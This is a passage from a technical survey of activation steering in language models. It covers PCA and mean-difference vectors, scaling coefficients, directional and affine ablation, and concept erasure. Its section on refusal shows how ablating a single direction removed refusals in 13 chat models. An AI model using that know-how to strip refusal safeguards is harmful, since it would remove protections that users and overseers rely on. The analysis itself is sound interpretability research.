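The labels ensure that every pair contains a contrast, and matching helps cancel unrelated variation, but neither guarantees that the first principal component will point roughly along μ. For the most steerable behaviours in Braun's study, the differences were on average about twice as long as μ, so their total variance was at least three times ‖μ‖². If this variance is spread over thousands of dimensions, too little of it lies along any single direction to pull the component away from μ. If more than about a third of it lies along one direction, the component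 can follow that direction instead.

With answer-letter pairs, PCA may find the direction that separates the letters instead of the one for the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter. Let ℓ be the average difference between the activations for A and for B. Suppose that the effects of behaviour and letter add, and that A is the matching answer in half of the pairs. Then each difference is μ + ℓ or μ − ℓ, plus noise. The letter terms cancel in the mean, which is why balancing the letters works for a mean-difference vector. They don't cancel in the second-moment matrix, which contains μμᵀ + ℓℓᵀ. If μ and ℓ are at right angles, PCA favours the longer one. Centring removes μμᵀ and leaves ℓℓᵀ, so PCA finds the letter direction.

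This may explain the corrigibility plots, since Im and Li used answer-letter pairs for their multiple-choice experiments. They attribute the result more generally to a mismatch between the direction of greatest variance and the direction of the behaviour. Measuring the cosine similarity between their principal components and ℓ would show whether the letter was responsible.

### Im and Li's ideal case

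Im and Li use a thought experiment to argue against PCA of differences. Suppose a perfect steering vector v* exists, so that h₊ = h₋ + v* for every pair. The mean difference is then v*, but they say the first principal component of the differences does not exist, because identical vectors have no variance.

This is correct for centred differences. With Σ_δ = 0, the variance is zero in every direction, so PCA cannot single one out. But without centring, the matrix is v*v*ᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is v*/‖v*‖, so PCA recovers the direction of v* exactly, up to sign. It also does so with alternating signs or after subtracting midpoints. Im and Li attribute their version of the method to Zou and colleagues, whose formula for functions has alternating signs and would therefore recover the direction in this case.

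The claim holds for a common implementation, but not for PCA of differences in general. Even as an experimenter writes better pairs and the differences become more alike, the concept contributes nothing to the centred matrix, so the result depends on whatever small inconsistencies remain.

Im and Li's example against pooled PCA is more robust. In the ideal case the pooled covariance matrix is Σ₋ + ¼v*v*ᵀ, where Σ₋ is the covariance of the negative activations and v* is a perfect steering vector. If the activations vary more in some other direction than along v*, the first principal component will not match v*. In their illustration, the two are nearly at right angles. LAT with random pairs has the same weakness.

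LAT can still work if the template makes the concept vary more than anything else. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each possible answer by the component of the model's activation along a truthfulness direction and picked the highest. Accuracy averaged 57–61% across three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 32%. The direction can therefore predict truthfulness, but this test didn't measure whether adding it makes a model more truthful.

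Zou and colleagues also see an advantage in working without labels, because people's labelling mistakes and biases cannot affect the direction. They consider this important for concepts that a model may represent better than people do. But as the covariance formula shows, the calculation cannot distinguish the intended concept from any other large source of variation without labels.

### Choosing the sign and the length

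The sign of a principal component v is arbitrary, so anyone who wants to add v to a model's activations must use labelled examples to choose the sign. For one of the TruthfulQA directions, Zou and colleagues chose both the sign and the layer using 25 labelled examples from a different set of questions.

Xu and colleagues compare the average projections of the two classes onto v and reverse v if the positive average is lower, which amounts to requiring vᵀμ > 0. Siu and colleagues pair positive and negative examples by their position in the data and reverse v if the positive example has the lower projection in most pairs. The two rules can disagree. If three differences have projections −1, −1 and 5, the first rule keeps v because their average is positive, while the second reverses it because most of them are negative. Neither rule reliably sets the sign if v is perpendicular to μ. In the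 pooled example with totals of 9 and 5, v is the first axis and vᵀμ = 0, so the sign depends on sampling noise.

In the SteeringSafety version of LAT, the majority rule uses only the random differences. The pairs are formed without regard to the labels, so the rule does not determine which end of the direction belongs to the positive class. Siu and colleagues choose an integer coefficient between −3 and 3 based on validation results, and a negative coefficient can correct a wrong sign. But their LAT adds a different direction at each of several layers and uses one coefficient for all of them. If the sign is wrong at only some layers, no coefficient can correct them all. Using the same random pairs at every layer would make this less likely.

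Labels can also be used to choose a length. Suppose we add av to the negative activations, where v is the principal component and a is a scalar. By the decomposition behind Im and Li's Theorem 3.1, the mean squared distance to the positive activations is then a constant plus ‖μ − av‖². This is smallest at a = vᵀμ, which gives both the right sign and a length. If v is orthogonal to μ, the best choice is a = 0, which means no steering. But calculating a this way requires μ, and adding μ itself gives a smaller mean squared distance.

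In practice, researchers choose the length by other means. Im and Li use the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, for principal components as for mean differences. These multipliers are all positive, so they cannot correct a wrong sign. They also limit an added principal component to a length of 3, while a mean difference, which Im and Li do not normalise, can reach three times its original length. Siu and colleagues rescale every direction, including mean differences, to length one, then search the same integer coefficients for all their additive methods. Lu and colleagues scale their vectors relative to the average length of the activations at the layer, so the same setting shifts activations by a similar proportion in models whose activations differ in size.

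### The Assistant Axis

PCA and a mean contrast can also give similar directions. Lu and colleagues studied the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, such as "consultant", "bard" and "ghost", and had each model answer 240 questions under each version, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (for instance, while the model still identified itself as an AI) or not at all. For each role, they averaged the activations separately over the full and partial role-playing responses. They dropped averages based on fewer than ten responses, subtracted the overall mean and applied PCA to the remaining 377 to 463 vectors.

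In all three models, the first principal component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" at the other. Lu and colleagues left the vector for the models' ordinary behaviour, as a helpful assistant with no role to play, out of the PCA and then projected it onto the components. It lay 3% of the range from one end of the first component, and at least 27% of the range from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

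Lu and colleagues then computed a direction by subtracting the mean of all the vectors for full role-playing from the mean activation for ordinary assistant responses to the same questions. They call this direction the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the directions are far from identical, but two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles. In their steering experiments, they found the Assistant Axis as effective as the principal component.

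PCA of one class ignores the distance to the other class, so the calculation did not guarantee this agreement. It probably arose because the roles ranged from very like the assistant to very unlike it. Averaging must also have helped, because it removed most of the competing variance before Lu and colleagues applied PCA. A single activation reflects the question, the wording and much else, but an average over hundreds of answers to the same questions retains mainly what is specific to the role. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, by contrast, the same components accounted for only 19–34% of the variance in the activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

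With PCA, the researchers did not have to decide in advance that likeness to the assistant was the main difference between characters. They did have to interpret each component afterwards by looking at the roles at its two ends. The first component ordered the roles in much the same way in every model, with correlations above 0.92. The third looked like a contrast between solitary and sociable occupations in Gemma, but between empathetic and blunt characters in Qwen. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector for repeating the work on another model, because the new model's first principal component might correspond to something else.

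## Adding a vector to the residual stream

Activation addition replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv,

where v is a steering vector from either method and α is the steering coefficient. If v̂ is the unit vector along v, the component of h along v̂ rises by α‖v‖, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. A negative α subtracts the vector. The experimenter still has to choose a layer, the token positions and a coefficient, and a bad choice of any of them can make a good vector useless.

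### Choosing the layer

Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by adding and subtracting each vector at every layer in turn and measuring the effect on multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar search on four models of about the same size. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so the best layer in one model doesn't reliably predict the best layer in another.

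A vector can also work at layers other than the one it came from. When Panickssery and colleagues added their layer-13 vectors at other layers, the effect was even larger at some earlier layers but dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by that layer the model has already used the relevant information. Activations also generally get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is smaller relative to later activations. This could explain a gradual decline in the effect, but probably not a sudden drop.

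Some recipes add vectors at several layers. Each vector stays in the running sum, so adding the same one at ten layers contributes ten times its length, in addition to any changes the layers in between compute in response. Using a separate mean difference for each layer causes double counting. Part of the difference at layer 15 is carried forward from layer 14, so adding both differences in full adds that part twice. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in its own method, which is fitted on unsteered activations even though each layer later receives activations that earlier layers have already steered. A coefficient of 1 in a cumulative recipe, such as LAT in SteeringSafety, therefore does not add the same total amount as a coefficient of 1 at a single layer.

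### Choosing the token positions

CAA steers only the tokens after the user's prompt. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) instead add the vector at every position of the prompt. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) add vectors for moral concerns such as care and loyalty only at the final token.

Steering more positions makes the intervention stronger at the same coefficient, because attention at later positions also reads the steered activations at earlier ones. Panickssery and colleagues think that steering every position limits how large the vector can be before the text degrades, and they suggest targeting fewer tokens. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports an extreme case in a comparison of methods that steer with features learned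 by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the best baseline settings produced fragments of web addresses when steering was applied at all tokens instead of only the last token of the prompt.

### Putting coefficients on one scale

The vector added to the residual stream has length |α|‖v‖, so the coefficient α alone doesn't determine the size of the change. Suppose activations at some layer have length 40, a mean-difference vector has length 8, and a principal component has length 1. With α = 2, the scaled mean-difference vector has length 16, or 40% of the activation's length, while the scaled principal component has length 2, or 5%. If the mean-difference vector changes the model's behaviour more, the reason may be only that it is longer. For a fair comparison, the principal component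 needs a coefficient of 16, which makes the two added vectors equal in length.

The problem also arises between two mean differences, whose lengths vary with the concept, the layer and the model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) treats raw coefficients on raw mean differences as a measurement error for this reason, and instead uses

h' = h + c‖h‖v̂,

where c is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same formula to mean differences and principal components alike, with c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

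An experimenter can measure ‖h‖ at each token or use one typical value for the layer. The choice probably matters little in later layers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of activation lengths in those layers was at most 8.5% of the mean in four models, and at most 14.6% in a wider set of eight models. These figures come only from the last tokens of question–answer pairs, so lengths at other positions may vary more.

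Vectors of equal length can have very different effects. Raj compared mean-difference vectors with random vectors of the same length at 109 settings. The mean-difference vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random vectors hardly changed it. Equalising lengths before comparing methods isolates the effect of direction.

### Why large additions damage text

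The residual-stream equations given earlier left out normalisation. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' fuller version, attention and the MLP each read a normalised copy of the activation, LN(h), instead of h itself. The most common forms of LN rescale a vector to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. The model normalises once more before it computes its output scores. Later components therefore respond to the direction of h' and hardly at all to its length, and a long steering vector can largely determine that direction.

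Suppose that ‖h‖ = 10 and the added vector is at right angles to h and has length a. The new length is √(100 + a²), and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is

cos(h, h') = 10 / √(100 + a²).

If normalisation brings h' back to length 10, the original activation shrinks to 89% of its former length when a = 5 and to 45% when a = 20. At a = 20, the steering vector is twice as long as the original activation. The difference between any two prompts at that position shrinks in about the same proportion, so the model has less information for choosing a word that fits the text.

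Later layers are also less able to correct the damage. Their input is normalised, so their outputs stay about the same size even though the stream they add to has grown. A common remedy is to shorten h' to the length of h, which restores the usual weight of those outputs but leaves the cosine at 0.45. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines this rescaling with a limit on the component along v, and reports a consistent and sizeable benefit. According to the paper, strong steering without such measures can cause repetition and less fluent text.

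Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that if every position is steered, the output scores approach LN(v)Wᵀ as α grows without limit, where W is the matrix that converts activations into token scores. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model there makes the same predictions whatever the user wrote. In their experiments, a coefficient of 200 on a vector for joy made "happiness" and "laughter" some of the most likely next tokens, and a vector for mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

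They also analyse smaller coefficients, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, while the probability of a few tokens keeps rising. When α is small, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text, measured by cross-entropy, grows in proportion to α². It has no linear term because the unsteered model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the added error. The probability of the target concept follows an S-curve and at first rises roughly in proportion to α, so modest steering gains more probability for the same added error than strong steering does.

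Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested real transformers, to which a theorem about such a simple model need not apply. On a million tokens of web text, they found the same U-shaped performance loss around α = 0. The S-curve was less regular. It is also a lenient measure of success, because the language model that judged the outputs was told to accept any word related to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence.

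Normalisation can weaken a vector as well as amplify its share. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) attributes the poor results of steering vectors trained at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model, to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. Inserting the vector just after that step made the results almost as good as those for the next layer.

### The same shift for every prompt

Adding a vector changes an activation by the same amount regardless of how much of the concept it already contains. Suppose a direction tracks weddings, and the activation's component along it is 1 for a prompt about tax returns and 6 for a prompt about bridesmaids. The table compares adding and subtracting the vector with removing the component.

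| Intervention | Tax prompt | Bridesmaids prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Add a vector of length 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Subtract a vector of length 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector leaves the tax prompt with slightly less of the wedding component than the bridesmaids prompt had originally, and may leave the bridesmaids prompt with more than any natural text has. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this problem using a pear vector, which brings pears into the output even when the prompt has nothing to do with fruit. To address the problem, they scale the intervention to the input.

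*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that adding a refusal vector to Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same coefficient led to different refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The paper treats this as a defect if the aim is to control the behaviour completely, which requires setting the activation's component along the vector to a chosen level. If the aim is only to make a behaviour more or less likely, letting the prompt keep its influence may be better.

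Subtracting a vector has the same effect as removing the concept only when the component equals the length subtracted, though people often describe subtraction as removal. In the table, subtraction leaves some of the concept in the bridesmaids prompt and pushes the tax prompt past zero, to a value that later layers may treat as the opposite of weddings or that may never have occurred in training. Unlike removal, subtraction also keeps the gap of 5 between the prompts, so later layers can still use this component to identify the one about weddings.

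Subtracting a vector does not reliably have the opposite effect to adding it. Raj had a language model rate free-text answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. For sycophancy, subtraction lowered the average rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and addition raised it to 2.77. For hallucination, the tendency to make things up, both subtraction and addition raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. One possible reason is that any disturbance makes a model less accurate, which could outweigh the intended effect of subtraction. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgements.

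### What addition costs in ability

Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model on 570 MMLU questions, each cut down to two options. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. When they added or subtracted each of seven behaviour vectors (multipliers of 1 and −1), the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they describe as no significant effect. But guessing would give about 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over chance. Six of the seven vectors lowered the score when subtracted, and only two did when added.

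Raj asked how much steering is possible without exceeding a fixed loss of ability. The study steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models, giving 56 cases. For each case, Raj first chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, then tried coefficients up to 2 in steps of 0.5. The chosen coefficient had to keep losses within a limit on each of three tests: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. Finally, Raj tested both the behaviour and the abilities on new questions.

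| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable coefficient | Of these, cases that passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a 1-point margin is small for tests of this size.

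The settings chosen under the 3-point limit did more harm on tests not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. This estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by an average of 6.63% on Wikipedia text. The underlying prediction loss tended to increase with the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation (rank correlation 0.82).

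The number of steered tokens may explain why performance fell more on mathematics. An MMLU answer depends on a single prediction, but a worked solution can take hundreds of tokens. Steering adds the vector at each one, and each new token also depends on the steered text before it. Under some settings, Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice tests cannot detect.

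## Removing a direction by directional ablation

Directional ablation sets the component of an activation along one direction to zero and leaves everything at right angles to that direction as it was. For a unit vector r̂, it replaces h with

h' = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh).

Here r̂(r̂ᵀh) is the part of h that lies along r̂. Take h = (4, 2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 4, so the part along r̂ is (2.4, 3.2, 0). Subtracting it gives

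h' = (1.6, −1.2, 1).

The new component along r̂ is 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, so a second projection would change nothing. The individual coordinates are not zero, and the second has changed sign, because r̂ does not lie along any axis.

Unlike addition, ablation needs no steering coefficient, because it subtracts the activation's own component along r̂. The activation above moves a distance of 4. An activation of (4, −2.9, 1) has a component of only 0.08 along the same r̂, so it moves a distance of 0.08, to (3.952, −2.964, 1). Ablation therefore barely changes an activation whose component along r̂ is already near zero.

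### Every layer and every position

Later layers can add a direction back after it is removed, so Arditi and colleagues project it out at every token position and twice in each layer, once on entry and once between attention and the MLP. For a 32-layer model, this means 64 projections per token.

Repeating the projection matters because later layers can rebuild a concept after a single projection. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that ablation at the best single site suppressed a concept only partly in every model tested. The result was measured at the final layer, so projecting closer to that layer left fewer layers to rebuild the concept.

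This rebuilding is especially clear in looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the direction of a concept that the model needed to answer a question. One looped model, Ouro, then kept only 71% of its answers. But it kept all of them when the direction was removed in the second loop alone, because later loops derived the concept again. In Huginn, another looped model, removing the direction only in the last part of the computation had exactly the same effect as removing it throughout.

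If an experimenter ablates a direction only at the last token, attention can bring the concept back from earlier tokens, where the direction has not been removed.

Using the same r̂ at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues do, assumes that the concept keeps roughly the same direction as the activations move through the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) instead computes separate directions for each layer, because the directions in its experiments rotate with depth. It also removes several directions at once. After converting them into perpendicular unit vectors q̂₁, q̂₂ and so on, it subtracts the component along each:

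h' = h − Σᵢ q̂ᵢ(q̂ᵢᵀh).

### When ablation is gentler than addition

Adding or subtracting a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation moves each activation h by |r̂ᵀh|, the size of its component along r̂. If that component is near zero for text without the concept, ablation mostly changes the activations for text that contains the concept.

This argument depends on where the ordinary activations lie. Suppose that r̂ points along the mean difference μ, and that on examples without the concept the component has mean m₋ and variance s₋². The average squared distance that a single ablation moves these examples is

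m₋² + s₋²,

whereas subtracting the full mean-difference vector moves each of them by a squared distance of ‖μ‖². Ablation is the smaller change if m₋² + s₋² is less than ‖μ‖². With m₋ = 0.5, s₋ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 4, the two quantities are 1.25 and 16, so ablation is much gentler.

Now suppose that the component averages 10 without the concept and 14 with it. The mean difference still has length 4, but ablation moves examples without the concept by an average squared distance of 101, compared with 16 for subtracting the mean difference. Ablation also sets the component to zero in both classes, although neither class averaged near zero before. This problem can't be detected from the mean difference, because subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the level they share. Affine ablation avoids it by setting the component to a reference level instead of zero.

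*MidSteer* (2026) proves a formal version of this condition. If activations have mean zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations between directions, projecting out the mean difference removes all linear information about the concept with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. ojorgensen's experiments with mean-centring showed that real activations at a given layer share a large common component, so experimenters cannot assume the mean is zero.

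Ablating a concept also inevitably disrupts the model if nearly all text contains that concept and the model relies on it. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a more refined projection of the same name, erased part of speech (the distinction between nouns, verbs and so on) at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Projecting out an equally large set of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the harm came from losing these particular directions rather than from projection itself.

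### What the projection erases

Projecting out the mean difference makes the two class means equal. If r̂ = μ/‖μ‖, then r̂ᵀμ = ‖μ‖, and the difference between the means after projection is

μ − r̂(r̂ᵀμ) = μ − r̂‖μ‖ = 0.

If the class means are equal, a linear classifier's average score is the same in both classes, whatever its weights are. Replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected convex loss, as in Belrose's argument. Because the two averages are equal, this replacement gives a constant guess that does at least as well as the classifier, so no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess. *LEACE* calls this property linear guardedness and also proves the converse: if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, the class means must be equal.

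According to EleutherAI, neutralising the mean-difference direction is both necessary and sufficient for erasing all linear information about a two-class concept. Ablating a principal component instead can leave some of that information behind. If the component is at an angle θ to the mean-difference vector μ, projecting it out leaves a distance of ‖μ‖ sin θ between the class means. At 45 degrees, roughly the angle that Lu and colleagues found between their two directions, about 71% of the original distance remains. If the component is perpendicular to μ, the full distance remains.

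The guarantee applies only to convex losses, so it does not cover accuracy. Suppose the remaining scores are −1, −1 and 2 for three positive examples, and 1, 1 and −2 for three negative ones. Both classes average zero, yet a rule that labels every example with a score below zero as positive is right on four of the six. A classifier trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss, would not find this rule and would give every example the same score.

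The proof also applies only to the layer and token position where the experimenter computed μ, and only if nothing earlier in the model has changed. Ablation at every layer breaks the second condition. Removing r̂ from the early layers changes the activations at the original layer, so their class means may differ along a new direction. At other layers, r̂ may never have matched the mean difference. *LEACE* addresses this by computing its projections one layer at a time, each from activations that the earlier projections have altered. *Geometric Evolution Maps* similarly warns that ablation at one layer can make a direction computed for a later layer out of date.

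Ablating at every layer ensures only that the component along r̂ is zero after each projection. The concept may still be readable along other directions, and nonlinear computation can put it there. Suppose that on some other axis, wedding texts have the value 3 or −3 equally often, while all other texts have 0. Both classes have a mean of zero, and no linear classifier on this axis can separate them, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. An MLP can compute something similar and write the result to a new direction, where a linear classifier at the next layer could read it.

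Two groups of texts can also have equal means over a whole dataset but differ linearly within parts of it. Suppose that three quarters of the wedding texts and one quarter of the others are formal, and that formality can still be read from some axis after the ablation. The average values on this axis could be as follows.

| | Informal | Formal | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding texts | −2 | 2 | 1 |
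| Other texts | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The overall averages match, so the condition for erasure holds on this axis. But within both the formal and the informal group, wedding texts score 2 points lower than the others. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two attributes are associated, erasing one over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased one linearly readable within groups, as happens here. They found such leftovers in all four image models they tested on photographs of celebrities. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube stayed detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They used LEACE, so a more refined projection does not avoid the problem. They also note that erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to compute the projection.

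### Refusal in 13 chat models

Most later work on directional ablation builds on the study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. They ablated a direction to test whether the model needs it to refuse, in which case the refusals should stop. They also added the same direction to test whether it is enough to cause refusal, in which case the model should refuse where it previously did not.

The 13 open models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate mean-difference vectors at many layers and token positions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. They used another 32 prompts of each kind for validation, ranking the candidates by how much ablation reduced refusal and rejecting any that failed to induce refusal when added. They also rejected candidates from the last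 fifth of the layers, because removing one of these might only stop the model from writing particular words. They then chose one vector from those that remained.

Arditi and colleagues also filtered candidates by their side effects. They ablated each candidate while the model read harmless prompts, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and they rejected candidates with an average divergence of 0.1 or more.

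Both interventions had the predicted effect on refusal in all 13 models. This supports a causal role for the direction, though later researchers dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. The experiment also doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of its effect, but say it could represent something like harm or danger. They also compared four chat models with their base models, the versions before any training to follow instructions or refuse. In the base models too, cosine similarity with the direction was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Training a model to refuse therefore seems to reuse an existing representation instead of creating one.

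*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran a similar test on a different behaviour, in which a model's answers derail. It projected a direction from layer 40 out of all 80 layers in two tests, each time computing the direction from one half of the items. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers, so the disturbance from projecting at 80 layers probably does not explain the effect. The direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

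### Side effects and the comparison with subtraction

To measure side effects, Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into each model permanently, which is mathematically equivalent to applying it during a run. The table shows the percentage-point change in score for the largest model in each family on four of the tests introduced earlier.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
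| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores for general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed close to their original levels, with gains about as common as losses. The smaller models mostly showed the same pattern, but Qwen 7B's scores fell by 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, both statistically significant drops. Ablating a direction that passes the filter for side effects on harmless prompts can therefore still reduce a model's mathematical ability.

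TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the table and by up to 5.9 points among the smaller models. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. On this account, the scores fell partly because ablation removed refusal as intended, and a model's tendency to refuse may also help it reject false premises. The model is still less truthful for its users, even if the fall has this cause.

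Arditi and colleagues also compared ablation with subtracting the same mean-difference vector. They ablated at every layer but subtracted at only one, in both cases at all token positions. Both interventions reduced refusal by similar amounts, so their side effects can be compared. The next table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss, averaged here over the 13 models in their results. The Pile is a large collection of text, much of it from the web, and Alpaca contains instructions with answers.

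| Text | Average increase under ablation | Average increase under subtraction | Models in which subtraction gave the higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.004 | 0.160 | 13 of 13 |
| Answers in Alpaca | 0.010 | 0.093 | 9 of 13 |
| Each model's own answers to Alpaca instructions | 0.023 | 0.313 | 13 of 13 |

Ablation was much less disruptive on average, even though it intervened at every layer. Arditi and colleagues explain the difference with a plot of activations from Gemma 7B. Subtraction brings the activations for harmful prompts close to those for harmless ones, but pushes the harmless ones far outside their usual range. Ablation moves the harmless ones much less. This is the favourable case in the earlier calculation, in which ordinary text has a component near zero along the direction.

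In four of the five Llama models, however, subtraction gave a lower loss than ablation on the Alpaca answers. In three of those four, the loss was also lower than the unmodified model's.

Arditi and colleagues' selection method may also have favoured ablation. Their KL filter removed directions that disturbed the model's outputs on harmless prompts when ablated, but they had no such filter for subtraction. They also subtracted each vector at its full length, and a smaller coefficient might have reduced refusal nearly as much while raising the loss less. It would be fairer to choose the direction and strength separately for each intervention, then compare losses at the same reduction in refusal.

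### Ablation during fine-tuning

The experiments so far apply ablation to a model that has finished training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) apply it during further training (fine-tuning) to influence what the model learns. A model trained on a narrow task may pick up an unwanted habit that also fits the training examples and then show it outside that task. The researchers look for directions that correspond to such unwanted concepts, using PCA among other methods, and project them out while the model trains. They report that this reduces unwanted generalisation.

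PCA has an advantage here because it needs no labelled examples of the unwanted concept. An experimenter can compute the components, then inspect the text that scores highest on each one to decide which to remove.

A simple explanation for the method is that training cannot make use of what the projection removes. Write the projection as h' = Ph, with P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the loss L, and by the chain rule the gradient that reaches the activation is

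∂L/∂h = P(∂L/∂h').

This gradient has no component along r̂, so it does not directly push training to strengthen or weaken the concept along r̂ at that point in the model. Training must fit the data using other directions.

But those other directions may be able to carry the same concept. *LEACE* (2023) raised the question of whether a model trained under erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that a model can get around a fixed projection more easily than that. In its analysis of residual networks, which include transformers, training rebuilds the removed information in directions that the projection does not affect. The effect is first-order, meaning it begins with the first small update, and it occurs in every block that writes to the residual stream before the projection. An early block can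 even keep writing to the removed direction, as long as a later block copies the information to other directions before the projection. In a language model, attention can also bring the information in from another token position.

Training rebuilds the information along Pw, where w is the direction the rest of the network uses to read the concept and P is the projection that removes r̂. If r̂ matches w exactly, Pw = 0 and this first push towards rebuilding disappears. If r̂ is only an approximation, as a principal component often is, part of w remains after the projection and training can use it immediately.

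This makes it harder to explain why concept ablation during fine-tuning works. The chosen directions may cover nearly everything the model uses to read the unwanted concept. Or training may stop before the model has rebuilt much of the concept, in which case longer training would weaken the protection. To tell these explanations apart, one could train linear classifiers on the activations just after the projection, at several stages of fine-tuning, and check whether the concept becomes readable again.

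## Ablating to a reference level instead of zero

Plain directional ablation sets the component along a concept's direction to zero, on the assumption that zero means the concept is absent. But training adapts the later layers to the values they usually receive, which may be far from zero whether or not the text contains the concept. Affine ablation instead sets the component to a level measured from examples, usually the average for text without the concept.

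### Why zero is an arbitrary level

Suppose the component along r̂ averages 5 for text without the concept and 9 for text with it, with a variance of 1 in each group. The mean difference then has length 4. The last column of the table gives the average squared distance that each intervention moves the activations of text without the concept. Ideally, this distance would be zero.

| Intervention | Average without the concept | Average with the concept | Squared distance moved, without the concept |
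|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Plain ablation | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Subtract the mean difference | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Affine ablation | 5 | 5 | 1 |

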